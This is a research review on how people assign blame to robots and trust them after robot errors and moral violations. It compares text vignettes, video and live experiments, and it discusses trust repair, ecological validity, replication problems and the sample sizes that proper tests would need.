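When a person and a robot work together, the robot's behavior can affect how people divide the blame between them. Kim and Hinds (2006) studied this with robots that behaved more or less autonomously. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, report that people in that study gave the autonomous robot more blame or credit for the outcome, even when its autonomous behavior did not directly contribute to the task. This could be a problem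 for justifications, because a robot that says "I left out two pieces because counting them would be unfair" presents itself as making decisions, and people may blame it more than they would a silent robot.

Kawai and colleagues had 48 people in Japan each play a money game with a woman, a small robot and a computer in turn. In each of ten rounds, the player and the partner secretly chose whether to ask for more money or give it to the other. Participants heard, falsely, that past players had earned 500 yen on average. The partners' choices came from a random schedule that always kept people below that amount. Someone who asked for more in every round would have earned 340 yen.

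Participants then rated how far they and their partner had each caused the shortfall and how responsible each was. These ratings did not differ reliably between the three partners. People who thought the robot was better at planning and acting were less inclined to see it as the cause relative to themselves, and those who thought it more capable of feeling held it more responsible relative to themselves. Participants could not talk to their partner, and the robot never explained its choices, so the experiment shows how people divide responsibility before anyone gives a reason. An explanation that makes a robot seem more intelligent might lead people to look harder at their own part in the failure, but one that makes it seem more emotional could have the opposite effect.

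Van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) varied whether a robot blamed itself or its human partner for a failure in a shared task, and whether that blame was correct. People rated the robot more positively when it blamed itself, apparently most of all when it was not at fault. The scorekeeper does the reverse when it justifies the undercount by accusing the player of cheating. Someone reading the same story would learn a reason for the undercount without being accused.

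Of the live experiments, *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) comes closest to a moral wrong against the participant. In a competitive game, a robot promised not to use a power-up against the participant and then broke the promise. Zhang's (2021) thesis on how robots can repair trust gives two of the robot's lines: "Oh no! I hit the wrong button", which presented the act as a mistake, and "Yes! You're immobilized", which presented it as deliberate. The robot later either apologized or denied responsibility.

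According to Zhang, an apology restored trust better after the mistake, and a denial did so after the deliberate act. An apology for a deliberate act confirms that the robot meant to do it, while a denial leaves some doubt, even though the robot in this experiment had just celebrated the act. The experiment did not include a robot that admitted breaking its promise on purpose and named a norm it had upheld by doing so.

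Other research gives little support for denial. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory in *Would You Trust Me Now?*. Denial made people more uncomfortable than the other two, whether the robot had been incompetent or had acted without integrity. Lapses of integrity reduced moral trust more than incompetence did, while incompetence mainly affected trust in the robot's performance. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that denials were consistently the least effective response when a robot failed repeatedly. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, but after three violations none of them fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity.

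*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes a small Wizard of Oz experiment that tracked people's moral trust in a humanoid robot, about 32 centimeters tall, through a violation and a repair. The researchers excluded ten of the 24 participants because of technical problems with the robot, which left 14. Moral trust fell after the violation (p = .003), while the fall in performance trust was not significant (p = .07). Overall trust was higher after the repair than after the violation (p = .01). This suggests that people in a room with a robot can come to distrust it morally and then partly forgive it. But the experiment compared stages of a session, so some of the recovery could be due to time or further contact with the robot.

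The content of an explanation also matters. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites work by LeMasurier and colleagues in which explanations after a failure restored trust, and detailed explanations worked better than generic acknowledgments. It also cites a study by Wachowiak and colleagues in which trust fell further when a robot promised to do better and then failed again than when it had said nothing. A justification may carry a similar risk, because a robot that appeals to fairness gives people a reason to expect it to act fairly later.

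None of these experiments presented the same justification for the same moral violation to one group online and another in person. The live studies show that what a robot says after wronging someone can affect trust, and Phillips and Malle show that naming a norm has an additional effect on observers. It is reasonable to expect that naming a norm would also help somewhat in person, but the size of that effect is unknown. The live studies provide even less evidence about blame than about trust.

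### Why presence could weaken or strengthen a justification

The most obvious reason to expect weaker acceptance is that the listener has lost money because of the robot's choice. An observer can weigh fairness against accuracy with nothing at stake, while the player has to accept that fairness to someone else was worth her prize. If blame comes first, as Alicke and colleagues argue, she will look for flaws in the robot's reason. A justification also doesn't give her the money. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, an online study of apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence, favors compensation, as its title indicates.

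A live listener can also question the robot, which could make its justification more or less convincing. The player might ask how it knows where the two pieces came from, or why it did not warn her during the game. Good answers could persuade her when a single sentence in a vignette could not, but bad ones would expose flaws in a justification that had sounded fine at first. They could also lead her to accuse the robot of lying, as Robovie's answers did. A robot whose hidden operator has only a few stock replies is likely to seem evasive, so a live experiment might underestimate how well a justification would work for a robot that can discuss it.

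The player may also know things that contradict the robot's reason. A vignette reader normally has to accept that the player took the two pieces, but the player knows whether she did. If she found both under a chair, the justification only adds a false accusation to the undercount. If she did cheat and knows that the robot saw it, she should find the reason harder to reject.

How the robot speaks can affect whether people believe it. Zhang notes that people may find a machine's attempts to repair trust less sincere because an algorithm determined them in advance, especially if the robot says much the same thing in every situation. Readers imagine the robot's voice for themselves, but in person a flat tone or a three-second pause before "That would have been unfair" could make the reason sound prerecorded. Expressive delivery can also help. The guilty Nao in the experiments by Lee and colleagues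 was about as effective on video as in the room, so for voice and gesture, the important difference may be between text and the other two formats.

The reason also has to be one that a robot could plausibly have. Vonasch and colleagues studied an agent that offered people a cookie and $2, and explained the offer by saying it had eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot, though not from a human, and the implausibility made them suspect hidden costs, trust the robot less and accept the offer less often. An appeal to fairness is more plausible, but someone who thinks robots cannot care about fairness may react in much the same way. Meeting the robot in person could make its reason seem less plausible if it looks crude, or more plausible if it has just held a sensible conversation.

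Timing is easier to control in a vignette, where the robot's reason usually comes in the next sentence. A physical robot can speak before the player objects, during the argument or after she has given up. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a simulated emergency in which more people followed a robot out of a building when it tried to repair trust during a violation than when it tried afterward. If the scorekeeper explains the missing pieces as it announces the total, the player may never believe it is lying. If it waits until she has called it a liar, she has to take back the accusation to accept its reason.

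Politeness could make people seem more accepting of a robot's justification in person than they are. People often say "OK, fair enough" to end an awkward conversation, and some may do this with a robot, particularly when an experimenter is nearby. The student who went along with Robovie's score but still planned to find a human had not really accepted it. A private rating on a tablet would reduce the pressure to be polite, although participants may still hesitate to criticize a robot to the people who built it.

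Malle and colleagues describe a social pressure to criticize fairly, which could also lead a live listener to give a good justification more weight than an anonymous online rater would. If so, the justification should lower her private blame rating as well as soften what she says to the robot, whereas politeness alone should mostly affect what she says.

An experiment could separate several of these possible causes with one staged game and three kinds of participant: players who lose the prize, bystanders in the same room, and people who watch a recording. The robot would give an explanation to half of each group and a justification to the other half, and everyone would rate blame and trust in private. If the justification lowered blame equally among bystanders and viewers but less among players, the likely reason would be the players' loss or their chance to argue, rather than copresence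 alone.

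## Ecological validity: what each format shares with real situations

Ecological validity depends on whose judgment a researcher wants to predict. Someone who reads a vignette about a player losing her prize because a robot miscounted is in much the same position as a friend who hears about it the next day, but in a very different position from a player who has just lost her prize.

The reader and the player differ in at least seven ways. The player is in the room with the robot, can respond to it and is the victim of its error. Her loss is real but much smaller than the deaths and injuries in many vignettes. She has to infer what the robot knew and meant, and other people can see how she reacts. Researchers have studied some of these differences far more than others, and have mostly measured trust, liking or cooperation instead of blame.

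### Being in the room

Physical presence has received the most attention. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experimental works that compared robots in the room with robots on a screen or with animated characters. When the robot was in the room, people found it more persuasive, saw it more positively, and performed better on tasks. They responded to robots on a screen much as they did to animated characters. Li concludes that the robot's presence matters, rather than its having a physical body.

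A second review, *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), attaches more importance to the body, which lets a robot use gestures, gaze and distance and can make it seem more trustworthy, helpful and engaging. If Li is right, much of this benefit disappears when people see the robot only on video. Watching the video would then be closer to watching a cartoon than to meeting the robot, at least for persuasion and liking. This may not hold for every outcome, since the Nao's guilty confession changed how people perceived its mind as much on video as in person.

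Li tallied the direction of the effects, not their size, and none of the outcomes was blame. The findings could support opposite predictions about blame. People may give a robot they like the benefit of the doubt, and a more persuasive robot should be better at justifying what it did. But a robot's presence may also make it seem more like an agent, so that people blame it more. That would fit the high responsibility ratings Ray got in person for bad answers.

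Most comparisons of live and filmed robots also change whether the participant can interact with the robot. *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* largely avoids this problem. People moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed, so it could respond to them in both cases. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it either way, but were more likely to fulfill an unusual request when it was physically present. This is some of the better evidence that physical presence itself has an effect, though the effect is on compliance rather than blame.

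For simpler questions, film may be good enough. In the pilot study *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, people saw a robot bring an object from different directions, both live and on video. Their preferences and opinions agreed moderately to highly across the two formats, though the researchers warn against replacing live trials with video. A viewer can probably tell from a film that a robot approaching from behind would be unpleasant, but it is less clear that they can tell how angry they would be if it cheated them.

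In *Effect of scenario media on human-robot interaction evaluation*, Wong, Tan and colleagues (2012) presented social robots through text, video and live interaction, and found that the medium influenced several aspects of people's acceptance of the robots. The same group later ran experiments with older adults that also included interactive video, and the medium again affected acceptance and attitudes. Acceptance differs from blame, though, because it is an opinion of the robot as a whole rather than a response to something it did. A person could be happy to have a robot at home and still blame it for breaking a vase.

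### Taking part

None of the blame experiments described so far kept the robot in the room and varied only whether people could respond to it. A computer simulation is another way to study this, because it lets people act without a physical robot.

In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) randomly assigned 29 people to build block structures with a robot arm, either at a real workbench or in a web browser. Dragging a block with a mouse is faster than picking one up, so a traffic light signaled when to take the next block to keep the pace similar in both settings. Afterward, participants rated how safe they felt with the robot and how demanding the work was.

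People used the same building strategies in both settings, and none of the ratings differed significantly. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that simulation is a valid way to observe these decisions, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Only four of the 11 people who built the front part of the first structure first were in the simulation, compared with six of the eight who alternated between the two parts. The researchers attribute this imbalance to chance and the small sample, which is plausible, but a sample that small could also have missed real differences. The strongest sign of one was in how uncomfortable the robot's movements made people (p = .070). Hümmer and colleagues did not run an equivalence test because they knew of no sound way to decide what size of difference would be negligible.

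Assembling blocks also gives people nothing to blame the robot for, but the method could still be useful for studying blame. A researcher could put the scavenger hunt on a screen, have an animated scorekeeper miscount, and withhold a cash prize. Players could argue with the scorekeeper and would lose real money, but they would not be in the room with a robot. If they blamed the scorekeeper as much as people blamed a physical robot for the same miscount, copresence would seem less important than the loss and the argument.

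### Working out what the robot did

People in the room with a robot sometimes miss its error. In the campus library trial reported in *Oh F\*\*k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, a robot bumped into a table while handing each of 52 passers-by a gift bag, then tilted its camera down toward the table. Everyone recognized the mistake when the robot also said "oops" or swore, but about 22 percent of people missed it when the robot said nothing.

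That is only four of 18 people, so the true share is very uncertain. But a low average blame rating in a live study could combine people who excused the robot with people who did not notice the error, so researchers need to ask separately whether participants noticed it. A robot that comments on its own error gives participants information that a vignette's narrator would have given them.

The project also shows how hard it is to compare formats. Online, 76 students and then 98 American adults watched videos of about nine seconds in which the same robot bumped into a table, knocked over a cup or dropped a pen. In both online samples, swearing made people more uncomfortable than a mild exclamation. In the library, 35 percent of those who heard the robot swear described some discomfort, compared with 41 percent of those who heard it say "oops", a difference that was not significant.

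People may have minded the robot's swearing less in the library than online because the studies differed in ways other than meeting the robot in person. Online participants saw every version, which invited them to compare the responses, while each person in the library saw only one. The researchers had also dropped from the library study a religious oath that had bothered people online. When they reanalyzed the online results without the video containing it, the students' discomfort no longer differed reliably between the responses, but that of the wider sample still did. Online participants filled in rating scales, while the library results came from recorded interviews, and neither study measured blame.

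Once people notice a wrong, they still have to decide what the robot knew. In the potato farm experiment, telling participants this in the text had a large effect on blame, but no blame study has compared telling people a robot's mental state with having them infer it from the same robot's behavior. A researcher could test this without a live robot by filming the miscount and showing half of the viewers a caption about what the robot knew.

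### Having something to lose

None of the experiments described so far compared blame from victims and observers of the same wrong, so it is also unclear how much being the victim affects a person's judgment of the robot. Vignettes can describe severe harms, such as deaths, but readers do not suffer them. In the potato farm story, blame for the robot did not rise when people fell seriously ill.

Research on human morality has examined real stakes more directly, by comparing what people say they would do with what they do. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 people £20 and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could spend part of £1 to weaken it or the full £1 to cancel it. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the remaining money into as much as £200. Participants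 had met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock themselves, and they watched the volunteer's hand react on what they believed was live video. The volunteer was working for the researchers, who had filmed the shocks in advance.

Another 26 people only read a short description and said they would keep £1.53 on average, while the people who faced the real choice kept £12.52. Everyone in the real version kept some of the money, but only 7 percent of the readers said they would. The researchers had also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74 percent wrongly expected people to cause less harm when the situation was real.

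A second study by FeldmanHall and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that real money and real pain explain the gap. It used three versions of the task, all with imaginary money and shocks at stake. The first was a more detailed written description. In the second, people worked through all 20 choices on a computer, and in the third they also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock. Participants kept more money in each successive version, and in the last they kept about as much as people in the real one (p = .91). Those two groups had only 15 and 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of £2 or £3, but nothing like the original gap of £11 remained.

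The lack of real stakes therefore cannot fully explain why readers answered so differently. The short description left out a lot and posed the choice differently. Readers chose once between spending the £20 and keeping it, while everyone in the real version could compromise 20 times. For research on robots, this suggests that a well-staged encounter over an imaginary prize might work nearly as well as one over a real prize. It also suggests that a short text may be the least realistic format, for reasons that have little to do with money.

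Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a version of the trolley problem in a laboratory. Each of 192 students saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The five would get a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. Only 16 percent did not press the button, whereas 34 percent of the 83 students who read about the same situation said they would not press it (p = .017).

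No mouse received a shock, and many of the students suspected this. On average, they said afterward that they had been 55 percent sure nothing would happen. Only 12 had been completely certain, and Bostyn and colleagues got the same results when they left the skeptics out. Most students said they had felt very uncomfortable. Still, pressing a button is easier for someone who half expects it to do nothing.

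Before the experiment, the students had judged ten written dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. These judgments predicted what students said they would do about imaginary mice (p = .030) but did not reliably predict what they did about real ones (p = .406). Again, one result being significant and the other not does not show that the two relationships differ, and when critics tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept the correction in their reply, but point out that the test had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

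A much larger experiment has since found that written answers have some predictive value. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether to let two members of the research team receive painful shocks or to have a third person shocked instead. This time the shocks were real. The paper reports that answers to written dilemmas "moderately" predicted what people did, though Bostyn calls the connection only "very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, an essay about the research. The experiment also varied how physically close participants were to the people who might be shocked, but this had no significant effect on their choices.

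### Choosing and judging

These experiments compare an imagined choice with a real one, whereas a comparison of vignettes and live robots involves two judgments of another agent. The difference matters because a real choice can cost people money, which can change what they do without changing what they think is right. In the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, participants gave up money for every shock they weakened. A participant might keep £12, think that this was wrong, and blame anyone else who did the same.

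If everyone were like this participant, people would act very differently from how they said they would, but their blame judgments would be the same in both formats. Neither project tested whether blame changes, which would have required having one group read about a person who kept £12, having another group watch that person do it, and comparing how much each group blamed the person.

The results are still relevant to blame in two ways. First, a short description may leave out details that people need for any moral judgment, including a judgment of someone else. For example, a reader who does not picture the robot ignoring the player's objections may not realize that it had a chance to correct the score. Second, people often study blame because of what it leads to, such as complaints, lawsuits or a robot that goes unused. These actions have drawbacks for the people who take them, and what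 people say they would do may be a poor guide to what they do. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* points out that intentions may predict behavior less well when acting involves a high personal risk or is partly outside the person's control. For example, a player who rates the robot's blame 7 out of 7 may still decide that $20 is not worth a complaint.

### Who will see the answer

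Malle and colleagues expect anonymous people to criticize others less carefully, but none of the robot experiments varied anonymity on its own. Anonymity usually changes along with the format, as it did in the project with Ray.

Evidence about choices is inconclusive. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 15 of their participants how much they had felt watched and found no reliable relationship with how much money they kept, but the sample was too small to rule one out. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may try to appear virtuous more through hypothetical answers than through real behavior. If so, a private survey does not guarantee candor, because people may still want to look good to the researcher or to themselves.

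Real situations also differ in how public a person's judgment is. Someone posting about a robot accident under a false name is about as anonymous as a survey participant. A juror has to defend an opinion to the rest of the jury, which is more public than rating a robot on a tablet after a laboratory session.

### Judging from an account

Most people who form an opinion about a serious robot accident did not witness it. Jurors hear testimony, newspaper readers see a report, and voters may decide on a rule about such robots after reading a leaflet. They have usually lost nothing themselves, cannot question the robot, and depend on someone else's choice of facts. Vignette readers are in much the same position, so a vignette is a good model of how outsiders judge, though a poor substitute for the player's experience.

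Critics of the mouse experiment similarly argued that hypothetical dilemmas help us understand how people judge others, even if they do not predict what people would do themselves. Their reason was that few of us ever face such decisions, but many of us judge people who do. Bostyn and Roets agree with the core of this argument.

Reading a vignette still differs from reading the news or serving on a jury. A vignette states as fact that the robot knew about the pollution. A newspaper would more likely report that a former engineer says the robot's sensors had detected it and that the company denies this. Jurors hear from both sides, watch the witnesses and then discuss the case. Vignette researchers could easily reproduce some of this by giving readers two conflicting reports and letting them decide what the robot knew.

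Some evidence suggests that surveys can reproduce decisions people make outside research. In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between or rate descriptions whose details vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each detail matters. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a study of Swiss public opinion that uses this method, reports that when researchers tried to validate it, the results closely matched the outcomes of popular votes. Voting is a favorable case because it is a lot like answering a survey. A voter can decide from written information and mark an answer in private, usually with few personal consequences.

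A study of hiring gave a less encouraging result. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 applications to employers with job vacancies in Germany and recorded the responses. Eight weeks later, they surveyed the same employers about applicants the researchers describe as nearly identical. They concluded that such surveys are not suited to studying hiring behavior.

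Pickett (2025) argues that this comparison is invalid because the two experiments differed in the applicants' names and photographs, some of the qualities they varied, and how anonymous the employers were. Comparisons of robots online and in person have the same problem. In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold review 16 studies that checked vignette answers against observed behavior in areas including hiring, deviant behavior and mobility. They describe the results as highly heterogeneous.

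These comparisons measure decisions such as votes and job offers, so they do not show that vignettes measure blame accurately. A closer test for blame by outsiders would be to give participants a summary of the evidence from a real robot accident that a jury has judged, and check whether they divide the fault among the robot's maker, its operator and the victim as the jury did.

### What a laboratory encounter leaves out

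Live experiments are also limited in the harm they can involve. Bostyn and colleagues explain that they used mice because a dilemma about serious harm needs unwilling victims, while human participants would have to give informed consent. The later experiment with people avoided the problem by using mild shocks. Robot researchers face the same restriction, so neither live experiments nor vignettes show how a seriously injured person would blame a robot. Interviews with people whom robots have hurt, or the complaints they filed, would be more informative, although researchers could not control what had happened to them.

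Most encounters are also short. The students had known Robovie for about 15 minutes, and people in the library spent only a few minutes with the robot that bumped into the table. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants faced the same decision again after the first set of shocks, and about a third changed their choice, mostly so that the pain would be shared more fairly. If one earlier event can change people's choices, months with a robot could matter a great deal. The owner of a home robot may excuse a mistake because she knows it often mishears her when the television is on, or she may have corrected the same mistake five times and think the robot should have learned by now.

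The hidden operator in a live study makes the robot commit a clear error at a chosen moment, while real robots often fail in confusing ways. A robot may stop halfway through a task because it lost its connection or did not recognize an object, and the person watching may not know which.

Researchers have good reasons to prevent such failures. Hümmer and colleagues used blocks that compensated for the robot's imprecise placement, and an experimenter entered each human move into the system so the robot did not have to rely on a camera to find the blocks. These precautions made sense in a study of building strategies, but in a study of blame they would remove many of the faults that people have to interpret in everyday use.

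A laboratory robot has no obvious owner or manufacturer to blame, apart from the researchers. At home or in a hospital, people can also blame whoever sold the robot, installed it or ignored a warning. A live experiment that measures only blame of the robot may therefore overstate how much people would blame it in these settings.

### Three real cases

The table compares people in three real situations with vignette readers and with players in live experiments. Its entries describe typical cases.

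| | Vignette reader | Player in a live experiment | Reader of news about a crash | Patient harmed by a hospital robot | Owner of a home robot that breaks a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the room with the robot | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can respond to it | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Personal loss | None | Small | None | Serious | Usually small |
| How they learn what it knew | The text states it | They infer it | Reports, which may conflict | They infer it or hear about it later | They infer it |
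| Who hears their judgment | Researchers, anonymously | The robot and researchers | Friends, strangers or nobody | Family, staff and perhaps lawyers | The household |
| Time spent with the robot | None | Minutes | None | Minutes to days | Months or years |

A text vignette is a good choice for studying the crash, especially if it reads like a news report and leaves some facts in dispute. If footage of the crash has spread online, a video study would be closer to what people saw. In either format, researchers should ask about the company and any human driver as well as the robot, because readers will be thinking about them too. Bringing participants into a room with the vehicle would make the study less realistic, since almost nobody who reads the news encounters the vehicle in person.

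The hospital case has no single best format, because different people judge the same event. A review board works largely from documents, so a detailed vignette could represent its position fairly well. A nurse who saw the error in person was not the victim and may have worked with the robot for months. A live study could represent this position by staging a harmless error in front of nurses who already use the robot. The patient is the hardest to represent. A patient injured under anesthesia was in the room but did not experience the event. Such a patient learns what happened from other people's accounts, much as a vignette reader does, but has a serious injury.

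Broken promises are the easiest case to study realistically because the harm can be small, as when a robot promises to remind its owner about a phone call and then does not. The nearest existing experiment used a game in which a robot promised not to use a power-up and then used it, but its participants had only just met the robot. Researchers could instead place a robot that runs without an operator in people's homes for several months, have it miss one promised reminder, and ask the owner for a private blame rating that evening. They could also record whether the owner complains to the robot and whether she relies on it for the next call. A vignette about the same missed reminder would be better suited to predicting what her friends think when she tells them about it.

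## Replication and sample size

The live studies that come closest to measuring blame were small. Forty people met Robovie, 92 met Ray, and 106 heard the Nao confess. These samples are still larger than most in the field. *Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022) examined nine meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies) of how people respond to robots. The median sample was 37 participants in studies of how close people let a robot come, 29 in studies of children's trust in robots, and 22 in studies of robots at work. About three quarters of the studies of cognitive training with robots had fewer than 20 participants.

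The same meta-analyses mostly found small to moderate effects, which samples of this size usually miss. Suppose researchers split 37 people into two groups to test whether a robot's justification lowers blame, and the true effect is a reduction of half a standard deviation. They have roughly a 30 percent chance of getting a significant result. The difference in their sample must be at least about two thirds of a standard deviation to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the effect. If journals prefer significant results, published effects will be too large, and anyone who repeats the work carefully should expect a smaller effect or none.

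Leichtmann and colleagues also blame a lack of theory. When a repeated study produces a different result, something about it has always changed, such as the robot, the country or the year, and researchers without a theory can't say which change should have mattered. They can easily attribute the difference to the study's format, even when the first result was a fluke.

### When researchers repeated earlier work

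Ullman, Aladia and Malle (2021) doubted one of their own group's findings about trust in robots because the original study had only 42 participants. According to Leichtmann and colleagues, Ullman's team repeated the study with a different robot and 140 people, with the same robot and 200 people, and online with 396 people. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the team concluded that their main finding had been a false positive.

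If the researchers had run only the online study, they could have argued that trust depends on a physical robot. But 200 people also used the original robot, which makes that explanation hard to defend. A blame effect that appears in person but not online also needs a larger live study with the same robot before anyone attributes the difference to format.

Other replication attempts have had mixed results. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested whether people give a humanoid robot socially desirable answers, as an earlier study had found with a computer. They found no significant effect among 107 people. This is weak evidence against the idea that politeness makes people soften what they say directly to a robot, though the study did not involve blame.

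*A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot* (Strait, Lier and colleagues, 2020) reports a study run in Germany, the United States and Mexico, with 47, 51 and 72 participants respectively. The joint Simon effect is a pattern in how people perform a task alongside a partner, and researchers had taken it to suggest that people work better with humanlike robots. The study reproduced the basic effect, but two of the three sites lost data and could not test a second hypothesis, about how people perceived the robot.

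FORRT's *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, an entry in an online registry of replications, lists a more recent successful replication. In a 2025 paper, Laban and colleagues reported that their findings with informal caregivers who confided in a robot matched those of their 2023 study. The entry's verdict is based on the paper's abstract.

These cases are too few to give a failure rate. Psychology has a rough one from a large 2015 project that repeated 100 findings and counted 39 of the repeats as successful. The size of the problem in research on robots is still unknown, according to *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), a workshop announcement from the robotics conference IEEE RO-MAN. *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), from a second IEEE RO-MAN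 workshop, proposes a "Many Robots" project in which many laboratories would repeat important studies with real robots. In 2025 the organizers were still working out how to choose the studies.

### A robot that rebukes people, in person and online

One experiment on a moral topic exists in both formats. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) studied how a robot should respond when someone asks it to do something unethical. They recruited 31 people, mostly young engineering students, at the Colorado School of Mines. Each participant played Riley, whose two teammates were Sam, who had supposedly gone to the restroom, and a Furhat, a talking robot head with a projected face. The participant sat at a table with a half-built circuit, a tablet showing a clock and a score, and an empty place for Sam.

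A laptop prompted the participant to make four kinds of request while Sam was away. Riley could ask for the code that Sam would use to collect payment, ask the robot to shave five minutes off the team's time, ask it to agree that Sam was unqualified, or ask it to play a prank by pretending not to recognize Sam. The robot had four replies:

- a blunt refusal: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
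- a formal reminder, which began with an apology and ended "on this team, we don't ask such things"
- familiar teasing, which called Riley "friend" and asked, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?"
- vague surprise: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

The first two are direct and the last two indirect. Each participant went through all 16 combinations of request and reply. After each one, they rated the reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including how harsh, effective and appropriate it was.

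For the 2026 replication, reported in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific. Nearly all were North American, and their average age was 39. They read the story with pictures laid out like a storyboard, then watched four videos of about 10 seconds each in which someone else played Riley. Each person saw each request and each reply once, and so judged four of the 16 combinations. The robot, the wording and the rating questions were the same as before.

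| Reply | Harsh, in person | Harsh, online | Effective, in person | Effective, online | Appropriate, in person | Appropriate, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusal | 4.95 | 3.83 | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.76 |
| Formal reminder | 2.19 | 2.25 | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.85 | 6.14 |
| Familiar teasing | 3.27 | 3.18 | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Vague surprise | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.62 | 5.14 |

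The main conclusion held. In both experiments, people thought the two direct replies were more effective and more appropriate than the two indirect ones.

Mott and colleagues describe the online evidence as stronger and clearer, which is true of the Bayes factors they used to measure it, but the effect was no larger online than in person. A Bayes factor of 3 means that the data are three times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. For the influence of the reply on effectiveness, the Bayes factor was about 27 million in person and more than 100 quadrillion online. A Bayes factor depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, and the online study had more ratings (800 exchanges against 496) from many more people. Averaging the two replies of each kind, direct replies scored about 1.3 points higher for effectiveness in person and 0.8 points higher online. For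 appropriateness, the difference was about 0.9 points in person and 0.8 online.

A second result from the 2024 in-person study, that the best reply depended on the offense, did not clearly recur online. In person, participants considered the blunt refusal and the formal reminder about equally appropriate when Riley asked for Sam's payment code (5.77 and 5.87), but they preferred the reminder when Riley insulted Sam (5.68 against 4.45). Mott and colleagues therefore recommended "bounded proportionality", meaning that a robot should always be direct but save its bluntness for more serious offenses. Online, there was evidence that effectiveness did not depend on matching the reply to the offense (a Bayes factor of 0.12), while the evidence for appropriateness was inconclusive (1.28). The replication supports being direct more firmly than it supports matching bluntness to the offense.

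### Why agreement does not measure the effect of format

People preferred direct replies in both studies despite differences in sample, role, medium and design, which is a good reason to believe that the preference does not depend on the details of either study. But with so many differences, we can't isolate the effect of format. The students faced the robot and received the rebuke themselves, while the online participants watched Riley receive it. The students were also younger, came from one university and judged four times as many exchanges. If meeting the robot strengthened the preference by half a point and being an engineering student weakened it by half a point, the two studies would produce the same result even though format mattered.

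The largest difference in the table shows the same problem in reverse. People who received the blunt refusal rated it more than a point harsher than people who watched a video of it did. A rebuke may well sound harsher when aimed at the listener. The students may also have had different ideas of politeness, or have grown tired of hearing the robot call them unacceptable four times in one session.

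In these experiments, the human breaks the norm and the robot rebukes them. Participants rated the robot's choice of words, not how much the robot was to blame for anything. The students also made their requests because instructions on a laptop required it, so they had little reason to feel guilty or defensive. The agreement between formats is encouraging for research on how robots should talk about wrongdoing, but these experiments don't show whether it extends to people whom a robot has wronged.

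### How many people a proper test needs

Take the simplest question first, whether a justification lowers blame within one format. Half of the participants hear the robot justify its act and half hear only an explanation. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the difference in average blame between the groups, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. z₁ is 1.96, because a result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at a two-sided threshold of 5 percent. z₂ is 0.84, the extra margin needed for 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a justification that lowers blame by half a standard deviation, d is 0.5 and n is 2 × 2.8² / 0.5², or about 63 people per group. In the experiments with the confessing Nao, the standard deviation was about 2 points on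 a seven-point scale, so this effect would be a drop of about one point.

Testing whether the justification works less well in person takes four groups: justification and explanation in text, and justification and explanation live. Researchers have to calculate the drop in blame in each format and then compare the two drops directly, since it is not enough to find one significant and the other not. The formula becomes

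n = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² / D²

where n is the number of people in each of the four groups and D is the difference between the two drops, again in standard deviations. The 2 has become a 4 because the comparison now contains chance error from four averages instead of two.

| What happens live | Drop in text | Drop live | D | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The justification works half as well | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | about 500 | about 2,000 |
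| The justification does not work at all | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | about 125 | about 500 |

The first row is the more realistic case, since few people would expect a good reason to have no effect in person. It requires about 16 times as many people as the original test of the justification. The difference to be detected is half as large, which multiplies the required group size by four, and the comparison has twice the error variance, which doubles it again. Each group must therefore be eight times as large, and there are twice as many groups.

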